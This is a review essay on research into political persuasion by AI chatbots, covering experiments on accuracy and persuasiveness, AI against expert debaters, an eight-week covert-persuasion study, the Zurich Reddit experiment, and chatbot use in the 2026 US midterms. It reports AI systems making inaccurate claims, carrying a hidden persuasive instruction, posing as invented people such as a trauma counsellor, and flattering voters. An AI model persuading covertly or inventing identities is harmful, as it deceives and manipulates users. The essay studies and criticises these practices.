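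Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that inaccurate claims are a by-product of making many claims and do not themselves increase persuasion. One version of Llama persuaded no better when they told it to use fabricated information than when they gave it the ordinary instruction to use information. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. Their comparison across all conditions, which is more informative, found that conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

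False claims can become deception once somebody knows about them, even if they began as a by-product. A campaign that knows a third of its chatbot's claims are wrong, and keeps using it because it wins votes, is much like a person who vouches for a bridge without knowing whether it is safe. The accuracy scores, like any fact-check, would also miss claims that are true but leave out important facts.

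### Where facts help less

The information instruction does not give every model an advantage. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of people taking the chatbot's side, compared with a control group.

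| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| **November 2025** | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

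Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok but harms GPT. The evidence of harm to GPT is stronger, because the effect is large and appeared in two models. The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough that they could be due to chance. It is unclear why GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did worse with an instruction that worked so well for GPT-4o. The two experiments also covered only two issues, compared with 707 in the larger experiment.

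The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with how much people's views changed. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used these most when it had the plain instruction. But a chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the person has already been persuaded, so the association doesn't show that calls to action persuade.

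With the two instructions combined, Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments and Grok was usually the least. All the models were more persuasive than campaign advertising. In August 2025, the chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Because of a survey fault, people assigned to watch the minimum-wage video saw a blank page instead. The researchers used a result from an earlier study for that issue, so the chatbots' lead there is less certain. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical conversation had seven turns, so people spent much longer with the chatbots.

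Facts may do less to make people act than to win their support. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own name and email address. Talking with a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which compared eight strategies. Instructing the chatbot to use information was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst for getting signatures, with a rise of 16.2 points. Letting the chatbot mix all the strategies got the most signatures, with a rise of 23.7 points.

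Overall, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The experiment could have missed a moderate relationship between the two, because it tested only eight strategies and their effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 points. But a plausible reason for the difference is that opinions moved mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Supporters need encouragement to sign more than they need additional facts. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore gain little from making more factual claims, and could avoid some errors by making fewer.

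### The contest with expert humans

If a chatbot persuades by producing information quickly, it should have an advantage over people, who think and type slowly. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) tested this in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and they had the information instruction in the first three experiments. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

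One group of human persuaders consisted of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

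| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, which consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation but did not become significantly more persuasive. The AI's 4.1-point lead in the table comes from a separate experiment with the coached debaters. By the same method, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points.

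Even after coaching, the expert debaters matched the AI only when it had to keep to roughly their message length and pace. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message and responded in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The platform also prevented people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer, which probably put the experts at a disadvantage. The experiments did not test speech, where typing speed would not matter.

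Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, which suggests that inaccurate claims also contributed. Some of the models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05), and people were as likely to feel that they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This suggests that people's own judgment gives them little protection against a model that intends to mislead them, though it doesn't show that any of these models did.

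In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from the same firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise donations for Save the Children, for which the firm had raised over £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked well in the petition experiments. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

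In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reasonably objects that these donations were "fractions of a pound" and may reveal little about ordinary giving. People probably part with a small bonus more easily than with money from their own bank account, and a canvasser's skill may lie in securing larger or regular donations. The experiment also paid participants about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost around £2 and brought in an extra 21 pence. A charity that had to pay people at that rate to listen would lose money.

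Linch estimates that AI's ability to persuade in the broad sense, including mass persuasion and relationship-building, is somewhere between that of the typical person and the typical professional. This estimate rests largely on an impression that AI has had little visible influence in the real world, which is much less rigorous evidence than an experiment. But the estimate and the experimental results can both be right, since a chatbot may be persuasive in a text conversation that few people would choose to have.

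Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

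## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Lin et al. and Hackenburg et al. paid people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot, so every conversation was an opportunity to persuade. Most people use chatbots for other things, such as planning a trip or writing an email. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to work its message into those conversations without putting people off. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did this clumsily, inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments.

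Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler approach. They built their own chatbot platform, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks the researchers paid participants to get used to the platform through tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. They then randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups:

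- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- The control group (1,106 people) used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The open-conversation group (632 people) also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one plainly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of a survey.

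All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, it has supporters in both parties, and it comes up naturally when people talk about jobs or money. These features of the topic should have made persuasion easier.

The chatbot's secret instruction was to watch for conversations that touched on subjects such as taxes, automation or poverty. The chatbot should then explain what basic income is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If no natural opening came up, it should not mention basic income. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural. If a reply's closing paragraph seemed forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

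### Few openings and a small effect

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone in it to see one. On 9 September they added an economics story to the news digest, and a week later they added suggested conversation topics about the economy and personal finance. All three groups got these features, so the comparison between them remained fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

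| | Eight covert weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in share taking the chatbot's side on a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a persuasive conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. The researchers registered in advance that they would test only for movement in the intended direction, and the 0.034 is statistically significant by that test. It would be borderline in a test for movement in either direction. The 1-point change on the monthly payment has an uncertainty range from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect.

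The models could clearly persuade. In a separate test before the launch, a single conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### The effect on people who saw the argument

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat estimate, so it compares everyone assigned to the covert chatbot with everyone assigned to an ordinary one, whether or not they ever saw the argument. Suppose the tram company secretly instructs its chatbot to praise the tram, and 1,000 residents use it. Half of them never mention transport. If the other half each become 2 points more supportive, the intent-to-treat effect is 1 point.

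Leaving out the residents who never saw the argument would undo the random assignment, because people who talk about transport probably differ from those who don't. Including everyone also shows how much the instruction changes opinion among all users, which is what matters to a company or a regulator.

Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by the 60% of people exposed gives a rough effect per exposed person of about 0.057. Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, counting only people with whom the chatbot had argued the assigned side. The covert instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points among people who answered the final survey, which gives an effect of 0.068.

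This division needs the extra assumption that the instruction had no effect on people who were not exposed. That may not be quite true under the stricter definition, because some people counted as unexposed saw the chatbot mention basic income without clearly taking the assigned side. If those mentions changed any minds, the calculation attributes the change to the wrong people. The result also applies only to the kind of person whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to argue the assigned side. Its margin of error runs from zero to 0.136.

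Even so, the calculation helps explain the tenfold gap between the covert weeks and the open conversation. If low exposure were the only reason, exposed people should have moved by about 0.36, but they moved by only a fifth of that. Low exposure roughly halved the covert effect, and the arguments' weaker effect on people who did see them reduced it about fivefold. The researchers emphasise that persuasive conversations are rare in ordinary use, but the weaker effect on exposed people was the larger factor.

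A couple of sentences in a conversation about something else are a weaker attempt at persuasion than a whole conversation. Some of the covert effect had probably also faded, since most people in the covert group had seen their last argument days or weeks before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14, twice the overall figure. These people were not a random group, so this is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

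More exposure did not seem to change people's views more, either. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but their views changed by about the same amount. Because the overall effect was so small, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

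### A hidden aim, and perhaps a misleading picture

The covert chatbot had a hidden aim, and the researchers' instruction shows that they intended it. Participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew they might encounter persuasive information, but did not know the subject or which side the chatbot would take. The experiment provides less evidence about the other forms of deception because the researchers did not report whether the chatbot's claims about basic income were true and did not test people's factual beliefs about it.

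An earlier test on the same platform comes closer to measuring a false belief. For nine days in July, half the participants had a chatbot that argued social media is good for mental health, and the other half had one that gave a balanced account. The researchers paid participants to raise the subject. The first chatbot had instructions to leave out harms and never to present its case as one side of a debate, so it combined selective truth with a hidden aim.

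Attitudes towards social media became 0.17 standard deviations more favourable during the test and were still 0.10 higher three weeks later. By the final survey, nine weeks after the test, the difference had almost disappeared. The one-sided chatbot also changed a belief about a matter of fact. People's belief that scientists agree social media harms mental health fell by 0.19 standard deviations and remained about 0.1 lower for around eight weeks. But scientists do disagree about how harmful social media is, so some people may have ended up with a more accurate belief.

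### Exposure multiplied by effect

A persuader's total influence depends on how many people receive the message and how much it influences each of them. For example, a chatbot that reached one voter in a thousand and persuaded 10% of them would persuade 10 of every 100,000 voters. An advertisement that reached half of all voters and persuaded only 0.05% of them would persuade 25.

In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained a month later. The researchers then estimated what it would cost a campaign to get people to watch a video or talk with the chatbot.

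| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because of assumptions that favour it, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People pay less attention to an advertisement at home than in an experiment, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which reduced the advertisement's effect in the table to 0.05 points, but assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded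 voter, and the chatbot would cost several times more.

The chatbot would also be difficult to scale up. The survey panel has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for perhaps 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Campaign texts also get few replies, and one midterm campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbots, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). The models that Chen and colleagues tested later in 2025 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which would lower the cost per vote but would not make people more likely to start a conversation.

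These costs apply to a campaign that has to buy people's attention. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, and could add an instruction like the one about basic income at almost no cost.

### What a determined company could do

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. They argue that to have a larger effect, a company would have to persuade more openly, which would be easier to detect and would drive users away. The experiment supports the first claim reasonably well, since a chatbot that adds an occasional sentence about a policy is much less persuasive than one that spends a whole conversation on it.

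The experiment covered only one issue, and most of its features probably made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to hold ten conversations a week and steered them towards economics. In a heated election, where people have firmer opinions, the effect could well be smaller. On the other hand, fewer than one in a thousand invited voters enrolled, and those who did knew they might encounter attempts to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warnings make people harder to persuade, as did Orchinik and Rand, so unwarned users might have moved further.

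The instruction's restraint is a more serious limit. It allowed the chatbot one short mention per conversation, and none when in doubt. A company could be less cautious, train a model specifically to persuade, or choose slanted sources when users ask about politics, which would not require the chatbot to change the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Someone who has ten conversations a week would average one of these about every two weeks, although a few politically interested people probably account for many of them.

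The evidence that users would leave is rather weak. People in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and their stated willingness to keep using it was 0.14 points lower. But they trusted it as much as the other groups did, and the number of messages they sent showed no detectable drop. Payment may have kept them there, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary users would leave. Outside auditors could notice a change in a chatbot's answers if they asked it the same questions repeatedly, as the researchers suggest.

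Even a small effect can matter when a chatbot has many users. If one with 10 million users shifted the share on one side of an issue by 1 percentage point, 100,000 people would change sides, which could decide a close election. The experiment is too imprecise to show that this would happen. For 10 million users, its margin of error runs from 160,000 people moving away from the intended side to 370,000 moving toward it. The experiment does rule out a covert effect close to the size of the open conversation's, at least with this instruction, but it doesn't rule out one large enough to matter politically.

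### Invented identities on Reddit

Exposure is much less of a problem where people ask for arguments. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there between November 2024 and March 2025, as they describe in their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

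The system worked as follows:

1. It filtered out posts that required recent knowledge and randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three versions of the AI. One saw only the post. Another also had the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The third had extra training on replies that had earned deltas in the past.
2. For the personalised version, a language model inferred those details from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
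3. The AI wrote 16 replies, and another model picked the best by comparing them in a knockout tournament.
4. An account that appeared to belong to a person posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes later.

Some of these accounts used false identities. One claimed to be a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators listed these examples in a post that the AI Incident Database reproduced as *META* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared, so they knew what the accounts were claiming.

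The draft reports that 17% of the ordinary replies, 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of those from the model with extra training earned a delta. The rate for human replies was 3%. The draft also ranks the personalised AI above 99% of the forum's regular users.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that users had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments. The moderators replied that nobody had agreed to be an experimental subject or to have an AI profile them. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the approved values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment "one of the worst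 violations of research ethics I've ever seen" in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics commission said it would review such studies more strictly, but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish (The Washington Post, 2025).

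The results are weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but not to AI or human replies. The human rate covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who put in little effort, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had replied to, because the posts had since disappeared. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the AI's success rates would fall by more than half, though the human rate might fall too. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, although some of those comments were presumably later replies in the same discussions.

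A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. In the draft's example, someone awards a delta and gives thanks for raising factors they had previously ignored. The award could mean a complete change of mind or a polite acknowledgement, and nobody followed up to see whether any change lasted.

Linch thinks that being unethical made the experiment more realistic than others in one respect, since people who use AI to persuade for harmful ends will probably lie too. This is a fair point about how such people would behave, and the comments show that the models readily invented traumatic experiences. But the researchers didn't randomly vary whether the AI claimed a false identity, so their results can't show that the lies made it more persuasive.

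In Chen and colleagues' experiment on college fees, Claude told some participants that it was another person taking part in the study and told others that it was an AI. Both versions were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. But claiming to be human is a much milder lie than claiming to be a rape survivor, and an invented experience may persuade people by serving as evidence for the argument.

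## How campaigns used language models in the 2026 US midterms

In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used an AI caller named Ashley to phone voters and answer their questions. Ashley had a deliberately robotic voice and disclosed that it was an AI. A month later, Democrats in New Hampshire received a recorded call, commissioned by a political consultant, in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

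In the 2026 midterms, a growing number of campaigns used language models to exchange text messages with voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging the Republican congressman Riley Moore in West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), and has drafted a proposal to block new data centres that lack local support. He said using chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, but he saw them as another way to make people feel that someone was listening.

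The systems work roughly as follows:

1. The campaign gives the model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. Convos, one of the companies selling this service, uses the candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, as its co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026).
2. A person usually writes and sends the first text. Convos advises campaigns to introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask a question.
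3. If the voter replies, the model takes over. Carroll told NPR that his company's bots answer within 30 seconds and in any language.
4. The system records what the voter cares about, and the campaign can use this in later messages.

Some of these systems only answer questions and collect opinions, while others try to change people's minds.

Voters who get a text from a candidate's campaign know which side it is on, whereas participants in Lin and colleagues' US experiment were told that the AI was neutral. Voters may be less sure who is writing. Subtext, a texting company, and its partner aKillion sell a bot built around a "candidate persona" and advertise that the bot needs no manual oversight. A voter could easily believe that the candidate or a volunteer typed the reply, especially if a person wrote the first message. Nathan Rifkin, whose company runs texting for progressive groups, also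 worries that a bot could give false information or that people could goad it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice.

Josh Justice, who runs a traditional political texting company, told NPR that campaigns should tell voters immediately that they are talking to a bot, but that doing so defeats the purpose. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a person or an AI, which gives some reason to doubt that disclosure defeats the purpose. But the participants were already in a conversation, so the result doesn't show how many voters would ignore a text that began with a disclosure.

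### What 100,000 texts might achieve

Reported response rates vary considerably. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the AI texting firm Vector Political, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. Both sets of figures could be right if the firm texted each person several times or didn't count a one-word reply as a conversation.

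The campaign with a 1.7% response rate, which Tadepalli cites from CBS News, also found that 10–20% of respondents stayed engaged for an hour or more. An hour of texting can include long pauses, so they may have spent much less time reading.

If a campaign texts 100,000 voters and gets that response, about 1,700 people reply and between 170 and 340 have a long conversation. These figures measure engagement, not changes of mind, so estimating how many people the campaign persuades requires assuming an effect size. The table uses two, both based on Lin and colleagues' experiments. The lower, 1.5 percentage points, is about half the gap in Harris's support between people who talked with the two US chatbots. The higher, 5 points, is about half the largest Canadian gap.

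| Who is open to persuasion | People | Extra supporters, assuming 1.5 points | Extra supporters, assuming 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of those who reply | 170 | 3 | 9 |
| 20% of those who reply | 340 | 5 | 17 |
| Everyone who replies | 1,700 | 26 | 85 |
| Everyone who replies, if 10% of voters do | 10,000 | 150 | 500 |

Even these numbers may be too high. Many people who answer a candidate's text probably support the candidate already, and others may only want to complain. Some of the effect would also fade unless the conversation happened shortly before the vote.

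The first text, which a campaign could send without a language model, might matter more than the conversations. Ordinary campaign texts raise turnout slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. If the first text raised turnout by an assumed 0.2 percentage points among all 100,000 voters, it would bring 200 more people to the polls, more than twice the 85 supporters in the table's third row.

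Campaigns also learn from these conversations what people care about. Santalucia says campaigns have never listened to voters on this scale, and 1,700 replies is more than many opinion polls get. But the people who answer a candidate's text have chosen to take part, so they may differ from the representative sample a pollster tries to recruit. A campaign that changed its message to suit them could misjudge everyone else.

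Some Republican campaigns also used Aaru, a platform that simulates an area's voters with AI agents, to ask about candidates and predict how people would respond to advertisements, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Republicans who had used it praised its picture of local voters and said it was much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. Comparing its results with real voters' answers would give stronger evidence of its accuracy than their praise does.

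### The $187 million spent on AI-generated advertisements

Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that campaigns and other groups spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting such advertisements as in the 2024 elections, and that 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The $187 million is the best-known figure about AI in the midterms, though it has little to do with chatbots. The ratio is so large because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. The $187 million is what it cost to show the advertisements to people, which campaigns would have to pay however they made them.

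The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-generated advertisements. Its researchers followed news reports of such advertisements, searched for ones with an AI disclaimer, and looked for AI visuals in the advertisements they were already tracking (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). They had found 33 by May and 164 by early September. By October the count was 220, and advertisers had spent at least $137 million on them (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

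These methods mostly detect AI-made images and video. If a language model writes a script and a human crew films it, the ad looks like any other. The $187 million therefore doesn't measure how much political advertising language models wrote, which could be far more.

Some of the advertisements attributed invented quotes to an opponent. Citizens for Sanity, a political group, posted six that used AI to mock James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. In one, a lifelike Talarico says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist", according to PolitiFact. Another advertisement showed a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Viewers may take that scene as a cartoon, but an invented speech is easier to mistake for a real one. Whether either advertisement is deceptive depends on what its makers wanted people to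 believe, and Citizens for Sanity didn't answer PolitiFact's questions.

More than 70% of the AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers and so likely overcounted ads that had them. Michael Franz, a co-director of the project, says it catches obvious deepfakes but misses subtler uses of AI (Wesleyan Media Project, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*).

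Campaigns have a reason to omit AI disclaimers. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, researchers for the AAPC, an association of political consultants, added disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos. Voters became significantly more distrustful of the videos with disclaimers, so a disclaimer could hurt an honest advertisement as well as a fabricated one. In a survey of consultants, 20% of Republicans said it would be ethical to make an advertisement entirely with AI and not disclose it, compared with 11% of Democrats and 6% of nonpartisans. With disclosure, the figures were 68%, 56% and 41%.

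### Why the election results don't settle whether the advertisements worked

Tadepalli argues that the results are evidence that AI persuasion did not work. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI advertisements and lost badly. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Discontent with the party in power may have lost Republican candidates more votes than the advertisements won back. Campaigns may also spend most where they are already losing, which would make even effective advertisements seem to cause defeats.

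The polls don't solve this problem, because pollsters can misjudge who will vote, and that error could easily hide a small effect. Any votes the advertisements won early in the campaign would already be in the polls, so they wouldn't appear as a late swing. AI advertisements were also a small part of the total. The spending tracked by the Wesleyan Media Project was already approaching $2 billion in May, and $187 million is less than a tenth of even that.

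Tadepalli's argument is more convincing against the idea that AI advertising gives a party an overwhelming advantage. An effect of 10 points would have been hard to miss. Tadepalli says campaigns also acknowledged that the advertisements weren't very effective, but without a control group this is only an informed impression. A campaign could measure the effect by randomly choosing which areas see an AI-made advertisement and which see a conventional one at the same cost, then comparing how people vote.

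### Covert foreign campaigns

Covert campaigns are more clearly deceptive than most advertising because they hide their sponsor and usually use false identities. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, which means they did not catch on with real audiences. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

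These operations were meant to deceive, but they seem to have reached few people. However, OpenAI can only report the operations it detects, and clumsy ones are probably easier to detect than skilful ones. The scale also measures how far a message spreads, not whether people believed it.

Foreign propaganda can also reach voters through a chatbot's answers. If reliable information about a subject is scarce, a government can publish its own version and hope that chatbots will find and repeat it. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots correctly debunked about three-quarters of false foreign narratives on average. Ordinary search engines also return propaganda, so the chatbots' failures should be compared with what people would otherwise have found. In these failures, the government that planted the story intends to deceive, even if the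 chatbot's developer does not.

### Voters who ask chatbots for advice

Many voters start conversations with chatbots themselves, whereas a campaign's bot has to persuade people to reply. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites an estimate that chatbots get 650,000 political questions a week. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the estimate to help campaigns adapt, so it had some interest in a large number. Even a tenth of that figure would be more questions in a week than Vector Political had conversations in the first half of the year.

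NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT answered that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. On immigration, it had plenty of information about the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito and little about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. It did not guess at Anderson's positions, which was honest, but this also means that a candidate who publishes more can get fuller coverage even when the chatbot favours no one.

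Johnson calls ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot may select points that reinforce a voter's existing leaning, so that the voter becomes more confident without learning much. This would influence the voter without anyone intending to persuade them. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers who study such answers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias.

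The evidence is better on whether chatbots answer questions about voting accurately. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots about voting in ten states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Of the 900 answers to ordinary questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's chatbot twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. Across all six chatbots, only 55% of answers in Spanish were accurate and complete. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 89% in English and 82% in Spanish.

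The 12% covers only answers that the researchers judged could seriously mislead a voter, so it may understate the chatbots' failures. Most of the rest were incomplete, which the researchers defined as answers that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or being turned away. But they chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer tools, not the apps that voters use.

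The chatbots did better with leading questions based on false claims about topics such as voting machines or noncitizen voting. They usually refuted the claims, and no model endorsed more than 4% of them in English. Users who argued back might get a different result, but the researchers did not test this.

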